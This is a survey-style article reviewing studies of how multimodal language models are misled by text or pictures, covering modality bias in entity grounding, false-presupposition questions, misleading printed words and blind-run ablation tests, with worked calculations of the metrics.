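Poor picture captions explain some of the lost performance. The captioning model described a basketball court as "a crowd of people watching a game of tennis", and the tagger then made mistakes that it avoided with an accurate caption. Chen and colleagues rewrote the captions for 68 test posts that the text-only tagger had labelled correctly but the tagger with captions had not. The new captions raised the latter's F1 on those posts from 64.6 to 66.9, so most of the errors remained.

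### Errors from the text and errors from the picture

Multimodal language models encode far more information about people, clubs and logos than these taggers did, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that one input also misleads them about the other. Based on the grounded task, they conclude that models infer a connection from the text or the picture alone instead of checking one against the other. They call this modality bias and divide it into textual and visual bias.

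Textual bias leads models to draw boxes around the wrong thing. Besides drawing Iggy's box around Kevin Durant, one model matched "NFL" (the American football league) to the logo of the NBA (the basketball league). In another post, it drew the box for "Donald Trump" around a different elderly man.

Visual bias affects which names a model extracts and which types it assigns to them. Because of what the picture showed, one model extracted "Manchester United" from a post that did not mention the club. It did the same with "NBA". It also assigned the wrong type to "Rory Calhoun", a person, because the picture showed a cat.

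To measure visual bias, Ma and colleagues use the N-Rate, the share of the names a model lists that do not appear in the post:

N-Rate = listed names absent from the text / all listed names

If a model lists eight names and two of them are not in the text, its N-Rate is 25%. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the total twice, but the reported figures fit this simpler definition.)

With a short instruction and no further training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an N-Rate of 29.2%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 15.6%, and adding three worked examples lowered it to 5.8%. The same changes lowered GLM4.5VL's rate from 26.9% to 24.3% and then to 13.8%. With both reasoning and examples, two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MimoVL-7B, had rates of 13.2% and 24.3%. The training method that Ma and colleagues propose reduced both smaller models' rates to 0.2% or less.

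The rates for the short instruction probably overstate the bias, because a model could reasonably follow that instruction by listing a club whose badge appears in the picture. Worked examples make it clear that only names in the text count, which may be why they helped so much. A model could also raise its N-Rate by expanding an abbreviation, since the full name would not appear in the post.

Three other measures cover textual bias. They look only at text-only entities:

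- N-Pre is the share of the model's "None" outputs that belong to text-only entities.
- N-Rec is the share of text-only entities that the model lists with "None".
- N-F1 combines the two in the same way as an ordinary F1 score.

Suppose a set of posts contains 10 text-only entities. The model outputs "None" for six names, and five of these are right. N-Pre is 5/6 = 0.83, N-Rec is 5/10 = 0.50, and N-F1 is 0.83/1.33, or about 0.63.

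N-Rec does not show what happened to the other five entities. The model may have drawn boxes for three and left two out of its list, and only the three boxes resemble the Iggy error. Measuring this error therefore also requires the share of listed text-only entities for which the model drew a box. In this example, that share is three of eight, or 38%.

Ma and colleagues report N-Pre, N-Rec and N-F1 only for models they had trained on the task. For models without that training, they report how often the models add names from the picture (visual bias), but not how often they make the Iggy error. The paper's direct evidence of that error in these models consists of individual cases.

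The main results give a rough upper limit on how often the models draw boxes for entities that appear only in the text. With the short instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 59.8% of the names with the right type, and 44.5% with the right type and location, so the location was right for about 74% of the correctly typed names (44.5/59.8). With reasoning and worked examples, this share was 70% (52.3/74.4), even though the N-Rate had fallen by four-fifths. For GLM4.5VL, the share rose from 77% to 81%. The remaining 19 to 30% includes slightly misplaced boxes and visible entities that the model missed, as well as boxes for text-only entities. Prompts that stop a model from adding names therefore do not reliably improve its boxes.

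### Why a model draws a box for an absent person

A textual prior is only one possible reason a model might often draw such boxes. The model might tend to draw a box for every name, whatever the text says. It might also be unable to recognize the person's face and rely on the text instead.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAKE*, favour missing knowledge as the explanation. They argue that a model that has never learned a minor celebrity's face does not detect the gap and gives a plausible but wrong answer. When they prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to report its certainty about particular entities, it usually reported high certainty, but 63.5% of its results without a web search were wrong.

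They also report that about 54% of the Twitter benchmark is "unseen", meaning that an entity's name, type or image region does not occur in the benchmark's training set. This figure is a poor measure of which entities are new to a model, because the model may have learned about them from its much larger pretraining data.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a version of the model to search the web when it was unsure, and it reached an F1 of 75.6. A version that could search for text but not for images reached 72.2. The difference was 3.8 points on posts with unseen entities and 2.2 on the others. Missing visual knowledge therefore seems to cause some errors, but many remained when the model could search for images. A search can also return misleading text. For a post about a person called "Mr Tuff", one search returned information about a video game.

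A model with more knowledge does not necessarily score higher. Given three worked examples, GPT-4o scored 41.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.3 and Qwen3-VL-Plus 45.2, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the benchmark's labelling conventions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge.

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the Trump and NFL errors that Ma and colleagues report, since any large model has had ample opportunity to learn what Trump and the NBA logo look like. The Iggy error is weaker evidence against ignorance, because nobody checked whether the model knew Iggy's face. But in another case, a model trained with Ma and colleagues' method knew of Lady Gaga and still confused her with someone who looked similar, which they attribute to limited knowledge of her appearance.

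Testing models with descriptions instead of names avoids the problem of unknown faces. Ma and colleagues used GREC, a dataset in which some descriptions match nothing in the picture. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still drew a box for about 30% of these descriptions. This could be due to a general tendency to draw boxes, a prior that whatever the text describes is in the picture, or poor perception.

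Three checks would help to separate the explanations for a case like Iggy's:

- **Knowledge.** Show the model separate photographs of Iggy and Durant without the post, and ask which is Iggy. If it cannot tell, the case is not evidence of a textual prior.
- **Habit.** Put the same post beside a picture of an empty beach. A model that still draws a box for Iggy is probably doing so out of habit. So is one that correctly answers "no" when asked whether Iggy is visible in the original photograph, then draws the box anyway.
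- **Textual prior.** Keep the photograph of Durant and change only the text, for example from "Out with Iggy tonight" to "Still playing Iggy's first album". The first suggests that Iggy is in the picture and the second does not. A habit would produce boxes equally often for both, while a textual prior would produce more for the first.

The last check works only for people the model can recognise, because a model that cannot recognise the face should use such hints. It also needs many posts, since one changed answer could be chance and the same model may have both a habit and a prior.

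### When the name decides the link

Another easy textual cue in entity linking is the overlap between the words in the post and the name of a knowledge base entry. Suppose a post mentions "Jordan" and shows a basketball player. A simple overlap score might be the share of the characters in an entry's name that the mention covers. The country "Jordan" then scores 6/6 = 1, and "Michael Jordan" scores 6/14 ≈ 0.43. The system will link the mention to the country unless the picture and the rest of the text outweigh this difference.

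Some systems include such a score explicitly. *Multi-Perspective Evidence Synthesis and Reasoning for Unsupervised Multimodal Entity Linking* (2026) describes each possible match with 14 numbers. Eight are similarities between the texts and images of the post and the entry, and one measures how closely the mention matches the entry's name. The other five are summary statistics and indicators of whether the post and the entry each have an image.

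Overlap between the text and an entry's name is a sensible cue because people usually refer to things by their names. It does not help choose between entries that match equally well, so the picture becomes important in those cases. *PGMEL* (2025) gives the example of a short text that mentions only "Williams", with an image that indicates the comedian Robin Williams.

Mi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *VP-MEL* that existing linkers depend so heavily on overlap between texts that images contribute very little. In their example, a picture shows the badminton players Lee Chong Wei and Lin Dan, but the text names neither, so a linker that compares texts might choose the entry for the Olympic Games instead. To test linking without names, they built a dataset in which a box drawn on the picture replaces the name in the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early multimodal language model, ranked the right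 entry first for 43.2% of these items, and the larger 13B version for 32.9%.

*MECI* (Peng, Zha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much images contribute to a more recent linker. The table shows how often the linker ranked the right entry first.

| Dataset | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiDiverse | 79.9% | 77.3% | 2.6 points |
| RichpediaMEL | 85.6% | 85.0% | 0.7 points |
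| WikiMEL | 90.4% | 85.1% | 5.3 points |

Peng and colleagues also compare their linker with text-only systems and credit its advantage to both better use of the text and the addition of images. On WikiMEL, it scored 15.6 points higher than the best of these systems, which scored 74.8%. Without images it still scored 85.1%, so better use of the text accounts for about two-thirds of the lead.

The small effect of images does not show that the linker relies on name overlap, because its text input also includes the surrounding sentence and the entry's attributes. Also, only 51% of the entities in WikiDiverse's knowledge base have a picture to compare. A more direct test would use mentions like "Jordan" in the basketball post, where the closest name belongs to the wrong entry and both candidates have pictures.

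## Errors when the prompt or the picture contains a misleading word

A word can also mislead a model that has no list of entries to choose from. When someone asks a multimodal language model about a picture, the misleading word may be in the question, in text supplied with the picture, or on a label or sign in the picture.

### Questions about things that are not there

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a test called HalluScope to separate errors of perception from errors that the question causes. They picked photographs from COCO whose captions differ as much as possible. For each photograph, they chose an object that is present, a random absent object, and a plausible but absent object.

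The plausible object comes from co-occurrence statistics. For each pair of objects, Khayatan and colleagues calculate the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the two appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose baseball caps appear in 5% of photographs, bats in 4%, and both together in 2%. If they appeared independently, they would be together in 0.2% of photographs. They co-occur ten times as often as that, so their PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

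The selection then works as follows:

1. List the objects in the photograph. The candidates come from COCO's human labels or, in a second version of the test, from an object detector. A grounding model, which looks for the region that matches a name, checks each candidate, and a multimodal language model settles the uncertain cases.
2. Score every object by adding up its PMI with all the objects in the photograph.
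3. Go down the ranking to the first object that the same checks find to be absent. This is the plausible absent object.
4. As the present object, take the one with the highest PMI with the plausible absent object. Draw the random object from everything else that is absent.

One photograph shows a baseball game with a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a person. The top two candidates were "baseball player" and "baseball cap". The checks found no cap, so the cap became the plausible absent object, the bat became the present object, and the random draw produced a statue. This gave four questions:

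- **Present object:** "Does the image contain a baseball bat?"
- **Random absent object:** "Is a statue present in the image?"
- **Plausible absent object:** "Does the image contain a baseball cap?"
- **Presupposition:** "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

The last question falsely implies that there is a cap. The correct answer is that there is no cap, and another language model judges whether the tested model gave that answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the version with COCO's labels, which has about 3,000 photographs.

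| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

A noun in the question causes few errors by itself, since most of the models rejected over 90% of the absent objects chosen at random. It causes more errors when it names something that fits the scene, and the most when the question also presupposes that the object is there.

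The lower scores on plausible objects may partly reflect poor perception. A batter's helmet, for example, looks more like a cap than a statue. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In the baseball photograph, the object detector reported a cap, but the later checks rejected it.

Neither problem explains the further drop on the presupposition questions, which are about the same objects in the same photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B must have accepted the false presupposition in at least 81.5 − 64.8 = 16.7% of the photographs even though it answered that the object was absent when asked directly. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the minimum is 48.3%.

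The form of the question may explain some of these errors. A model can answer "no" to a yes/no question, but it has to dispute a question about a logo to get it right. LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to almost never dispute questions. On CP-Bench, which tests both true and false presuppositions, it scored 100% on the true ones and 0.5% on the false ones, about what a model would score if it accepted every question as asked. Its 6.3% on HalluScope therefore probably reflects a general habit of accepting questions as asked more than an expectation about particular nouns.

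### Naming a familiar thing

A question can mislead even if everything it names is in the picture, because a name suggests what the thing normally looks like. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of things altered from their normal appearance, such as birds and mammals with an extra leg and changed versions of well-known logos, flags, chess positions and game boards. The tests also included original and altered optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The main questions avoided names, as in "How many legs does this animal have?"

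Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted for a model relying on prior knowledge. The alterations were easy to see. People who looked at an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time, while the models averaged 2.12%.

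An experiment on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, suggests that the information gets lost after the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model's accuracy was 49.7%, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "4". However, part of the problem was weak counting. With four or five plain rectangles, for which the model should have no strong prior, the classifier scored 99.4% and the full model only 65.5%.

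The background of a picture also makes the usual answer more likely. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of biased answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background helps a model recognise the subject, which then triggers the prior. Removing it may also make the relevant details easier to find. Poor image detail is unlikely to be the main problem, since tripling the resolution raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

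Vo and colleagues tested how adding a name to the prompt affects Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. For example, they changed "the left shoe" to "the left Nike shoe" and "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle". Average accuracy fell from 18.42% to 13.67%, and biased answers rose from 75.14% to 80.46%.

More than half of the fall in accuracy came from the chess positions, where the models' average dropped from 26.6% to 9.0%. On logos, the category that includes the Nike shoe, the average fell only from 6.0% to 5.0%, and on animals it stayed at 0.1%. Accuracy in these two categories was already so low that it could hardly fall further, so the overall average probably understates how much a name can harm a model that would otherwise notice the alteration. Low starting accuracy may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 2.4 points while o4-mini lost 7.1. On chess positions, Claude started at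 9.0%, while o4-mini started at 44.1% and fell to 15.6%.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5, which scored 30.7% on the neutral questions, and Grok 4, which scored 17.7%. GPT-5 got 84.7% of the chess questions right but only 4.8% of the animal questions. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

### A text that contradicts the picture

A passage of text can mislead more directly than a name because it can state the wrong answer. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models from 2024 on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They asked each question with three different texts:

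- a matching text, which supports the right answer
- a false text, which supports a wrong answer
- an irrelevant text, taken from Wikipedia

GPT-4o wrote the matching and false texts for the photographs, documents and figures. For the web pages, the tested models had to identify the brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, and the false HTML contained another brand's name. The prompt warned the models that the text might be wrong.

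Deng and colleagues also ran each model with the picture alone and with the text alone. They then took the items on which these two answers differed and calculated how often the model preferred the text's answer when it had both:

text preference = text answers / (text answers + picture answers)

Suppose the text's answer and the picture's answer differ on 100 items. When given both sources, the model gives the text's answer on 60, the picture's answer on 30 and some other answer on 10. Its text preference is 60/90, or 67%, because the measure excludes the 10 other answers.

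The table shows results for six of the models. The figures are percentages, and the text preference is for photographs with a false text.

| Model | Photographs, no text | Photographs, false text | Text preference | Web pages, no text | Web pages, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
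| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 41.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 84.4 | 78.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 55.3 |

A model's accuracy on photographs alone poorly predicted its accuracy when false text was added. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best score of the ten models on photographs alone but lost 35 points with the false text, while Claude Sonnet had a much lower initial score and lost nothing. Results on one task also did not reliably predict results on another. A wrong brand name in the code hardly affected Qwen2-VL-7B but cut Molmo-7B-D's accuracy by more than half.

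The behaviour that Deng and colleagues call "blind faith in text" was not entirely blind. In their results, models followed the text more often when they were confident of the text-only answer and unsure of the picture-only one. This fits Barua and colleagues' finding that models weigh the strength of the evidence in each source. The false texts were strong evidence because GPT-4o had written them to be sufficient for answering the question.

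Some of the preference for text is unrelated to the strength of the evidence, however. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the picture. Larger language models followed the text less often. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, text preference on photographs with a false text fell from 85.5% for the 7B version to 67.6% for the 34B version. Instructions about what to focus on made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

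### Words printed in the picture

A misleading name in the picture can do similar harm. Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each test picture and asked the neutral questions again. o4-mini lost 6.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 2.8, close to the 7.1 and 2.4 they lost when the name was in the question. On average, the five models lost 4.5 points.

Contrastive models such as CLIP are especially easily misled by printed words, probably because the web captions they are trained on often repeat the words in pictures of book covers, posters and packaging. Suppose a training batch contains four book covers, each captioned with its title. An image encoder that recognises only "a book" cannot match the titles to the covers, but one that can read the covers can reduce the loss almost to zero.

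When a caption repeats the text in a picture, reading that text is a correct way to match the two, and often the only way. But the text encoder turns the caption "goose" into the same vector whether it describes a bird or repeats a sign, so training moves the vectors for pictures of geese and pictures of the word "goose" towards the same place. If someone sticks a label saying "goose" on a cat, the picture's vector may end up closer to "a photo of a goose" than to "a photo of a cat".

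In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five CLIP models of different sizes on RTA-100, a set of pictures of objects with misleading words. The models identified the object 50 to 61% of the time and chose the misleading word instead 31 to 46% of the time. The largest model was the most accurate, but accuracy did not rise steadily with size.

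They also tried to repair the models by finding and muting the parts that read. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and gathers information from them in an extra vector called the class token. It does this through many attention heads, small units that each decide which patches to draw information from. The repair has four steps:

1. Add words at known positions to 1,280 photographs.
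2. For each attention head in the last fifth of the encoder's layers, choose many random directions in the space of its outputs. Calculate how much each patch contributes to the output along each direction.
3. Average the contributions of the patches with text, and separately those of the other patches. The head's score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages. With averages of 0.09 and 0.01, for example, the score is 0.9.
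4. Select the heads that score well above the others in their layer, and stop them from passing information from the patches to the class token.

In one of the larger models, ViT-H/14, muting 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. The share of pictures for which it chose the printed word fell from 42.0% to 15.4%. Across the five models, average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 71.7%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1 point. Dyslexify, an earlier method that finds the heads by repeatedly testing the model on labelled pictures, reached 67.0% with the same small amount of data and 68.5% in its developers' own tests with more data. CLIP's tendency to choose the printed word therefore seems to depend heavily on a few heads, though muting them does not remove it entirely.

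The same approach does much less for multimodal language models. Liu and colleagues muted reading heads in the vision encoders of seven such models and tested them on questions about pictures with misleading words. Average accuracy rose by 0.0 to 1.7 points, a small gain that the paper's abstract calls substantial. One likely reason is that these models pass all the patches to the language model rather than a single summary, so information about the printed word can reach it through many patches. The method may also choose the wrong heads, since most of these models have no class token and Liu and colleagues had to use the first patch instead.

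Many multimodal language models are already fairly good at ignoring wrong labels. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports results on SCAM, a set of 1,162 pictures of objects with misleading words. GPT-4.1 mini identified 99% of the objects, whether the words were real or added by computer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified about 89% in both cases. InternVL3.5-8B identified 79% with real words and 68% with added ones. All three models date from 2025.

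The choice of misleading words strongly affects accuracy. For another set, a multimodal model devised misleading text to suit each picture, and GPT-4.1 mini answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 17.1%. The sets also ask different questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the pattern resembles HalluScope's, where plausible objects misled models more than random ones.

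Lu and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the words or their appearance caused the errors. They took 600 pictures with misleading text and altered only the text. Two models averaged 88.9% accuracy on the original pictures without the text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, lowering their contrast or changing the font raised average accuracy only to 64.6%. Replacing the words with nonsense or a vague term like "object", among other changes that destroyed the meaning, raised it to 86.6%, so the models were using what the words meant.

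A second experiment showed that a printed word mainly matters if it is a possible answer to the question. When the question was about the colour of a cloth, the name of a wrong colour hurt performance, but a word unrelated to the question had little effect, even if it named something else in the picture.

### When trusting the word is reasonable

All these tests use misleading words far more often than ordinary users do. People usually ask about things that are in the picture, so the noun in a question is evidence of what the picture shows, and a model that ignored it would make other mistakes.

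The scores on HalluScope can show how strong this evidence is. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 6% of the present objects and correctly rejected 81.5% of the plausible absent ones. Suppose a user asks about the colour of a chair, and 2% of such questions concern a chair that is not there. If the model looks and finds no chair, the probability that there is one anyway is

0.98 × 0.06 / (0.98 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.815) ≈ 0.78

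The model should therefore still accept the user's premise. If half of such questions had false premises, the probability that the premise was true would be only 7%, and the model should rely on its own reading of the image. A test made up entirely of questions with false premises penalises a policy that may be sensible in ordinary use.

But this argument only supports believing that the chair exists. It gives the model no information about the chair's colour, so a model that names a colour is guessing. A better answer would be that the model cannot find the chair, which is useful to the user whether the chair is missing or just hard to see.

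A similar calculation is possible for text supplied with the picture, using the results of Deng and colleagues. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 85.5% without a text, 92.8% with a matching text and 50.8% with a false one. If a share q of the texts is false and the rest match, its expected accuracy with a text is 92.8 − 42.0q. Supplying a text therefore improves this model's expected accuracy as long as q is below 7.3/42.0, or about 17%. The threshold would be lower if some texts were irrelevant, and the calculation counts all errors as equally serious.

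Fixes for these errors can also make a model too likely to reject accurate prompts. Khayatan and colleagues designed HalluVL-DPO to reduce false presuppositions. After training with one version of it, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on CP-Bench questions about objects that were present in the image fell from 88.0% to 69.6%.

Printed words are often the best evidence available, as when a sign names a shop or a packet names its contents, and a defence against misleading text can remove this evidence. The defence that Lu and colleagues propose makes two copies of the picture and replaces any text that might influence the answer with unrelated words, which differ between the copies. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture. Across four models, this corrected 68 to 75% of the errors that misleading text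 had caused and spoiled only about 1% of the answers that had been right despite the text. But on questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80% of its normal score, and only 40% when the defence used one altered copy instead of two. Such defences therefore need testing on signs, charts and packaging as well as on mislabelled objects.

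## Testing by removal: taking away the image, the entity or the nouns

If a model uses part of its input, removing that part should change its performance. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, turned this idea into a test called cross-modal input ablation. They hid a phrase in a caption, such as "girl", and had five models of the ViLBERT generation fill it in. Each model did this with the whole picture, with the part showing the girl removed, and with no picture.

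The models did best with the whole picture and worst without one, so they were using the image. Removing only the girl reduced performance much less than removing the whole picture, partly because the models also used the rest of the scene.

Frank and colleagues then reversed the test by hiding an object in the picture and having the models identify it with the full caption, without the phrase that named the object, or with no caption. Removing the phrase increased the models' error by only 0.5 to 3%, and removing the whole caption increased it by 1 to 10%, whereas removing the picture in the first test had worsened performance by up to 25%. These models therefore barely used nouns to recognise objects. Frank and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause, because they came from an object detector whose top choice matched the noun in the caption only 38% of the time.

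A test of a current model can follow the same logic in three steps, from the whole image to single words.

### Step 1: run the model without images

In a blind run, the model gets the usual questions without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, compare its accuracy with that of a normal run:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model that gets 80% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 60/80 = 75%. But if each question has four options, guessing alone gives 25%. Subtracting this from both figures lowers the score:

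(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 ≈ 64%

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported results for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three general and three medical benchmarks. Each model's average mirage score across the benchmarks was between 70 and 80%. When averaged over the models instead, scores ranged from 60 to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical ones towards the top. Guessing may explain part of the medical result, because one of these benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% on it with images could get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random without them.

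For three of the models, the paper also reports how many questions they answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The table shows percentages calculated from these counts. The last column assumes five options per question for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and four for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
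| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
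| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added, which would put every mirage score above 50%. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores are slightly below that. The scores are still high, especially on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

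A high mirage score shows that the text makes many answers predictable, but not that the model relies on the text when it also has the image. Suppose the model in the example above answered 100 questions. The 60 it got right without images and the 80 it got right with them could overlap by 40 to 60 questions, so it got between 20 and 40 right only with the image. Comparing the results question by question gives the exact number. Even on the questions it got right both times, the model may have used the image when it had one.

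The score also doesn't show how the model got its blind answers. It may have used general knowledge, cues in the wording, or test questions in its training data. The prompts in this experiment named the benchmark. In a separate check, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, presumably because the model had learned something about those datasets.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can reach the same answer without the image in two different ways. It may answer directly from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answer from that. The researchers collected responses that stayed much the same when they removed the image, and others in which the model said it needed the image. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could tell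 the two kinds of response apart 57 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few textual clues. These results are consistent with the paper's hypothesis of two processes but do not establish it.

The wording of the blind prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if there were an image. The instruction may instead have changed its reasoning in some other way. In either case, telling a model that the image is missing can make a blind test underestimate how much the model can infer from the text.

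Training a model on the text alone can reveal still more of the clues it contains. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. A general-purpose model that has not trained on these questions may use few of those clues.

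The mirage score differs from the mirage rate, which is how often a model describes a missing image without expressing doubt. On 200 questions without images, the average rate was over 60% for every model tested. A high rate does not imply a high score. For example, Gemini 3 Pro made up a Texas licence plate when asked to read one, but such inventions would hardly ever match the real plate.

A blind run, in which the model gets a post's text without its picture, needs a separate score for the boxes, because the model can legitimately get the names and many of their types from the text. Without the picture, the correct location for every name is "None", so any box the model draws must come from a learned tendency to draw boxes or from a textual prior.

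### Step 2: damage the image, then remove the entity

A model that scores poorly without images may still be using a shortcut. Half the yes/no questions in POPE are about absent objects, so a model that guesses would have an accuracy of about 0.50. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE in *Seeing without Looking*. Without images, six had an accuracy of 0.50 or 0.51 and Gemma-3-12B had 0.57. With images, all seven scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The models clearly needed the image, but they may not have needed the part that showed the object.

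Lan and colleagues first removed parts of the image at random. Deleting 75% of the image tokens (the vectors that the language model receives from the vision encoder) lowered the POPE scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3 points. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

The encoder mixes information from different parts of the image before any tokens are deleted, so the remaining tokens may still describe what the deleted ones showed. Covering 75% of the image in black before it reached the encoder lowered accuracy much more, from 0.95 to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-4B.

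Lan and colleagues consider even this drop small for such heavy damage. However, a model could do equally well without any shortcut by saying "no" whenever it cannot see the object. It would be right about every absent object and about the share v of present objects that it can still recognise, so its accuracy would be 0.5 + 0.5v. An accuracy of 0.77 would require v = 0.54, which is plausible if many of the objects are large, since a small part of a bus can be enough to recognise it.

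Another option is to replace the whole image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses blank images and wrong images from the same domain or a different one. The wrong images test whether a model notices that an image is irrelevant, which a blind run cannot do. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with related, unrelated and blank or noisy images. It reports that the models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57.3 to 75.0%. A wrong image from the same domain needs care, because the question may still make sense. If one chest X-ray is replaced with another, the model should answer "Is there a fracture?" for the new one.

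Lan and colleagues' most informative tests removed only the object in the question. They used POPE questions for which the right answer was "yes", and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-5 extracted the object's name from the question.
2. A detector drew a box around the object, and a segmentation model traced its outline.
3. In one version of the image, they blackened the object itself (the mask).
4. In another, they blackened the whole box.
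5. In a third, Gemini 3 replaced the object with something unrelated (the swap).

The table shows how often each model still answered "yes". The paper has no swap result for Molmo.

| Model | Original | Mask | Box | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
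| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | – |

The mask barely affected Qwen3-VL-8B, but it leaves a black silhouette, and a giraffe's silhouette is good evidence of a giraffe. Blackening the whole box hides the silhouette, and the yes rates fell further. The swap is the clearest test because it makes "no" the right answer, unless the edit missed a second object of the same kind. The models still answered "yes" to 27–63% of the questions.

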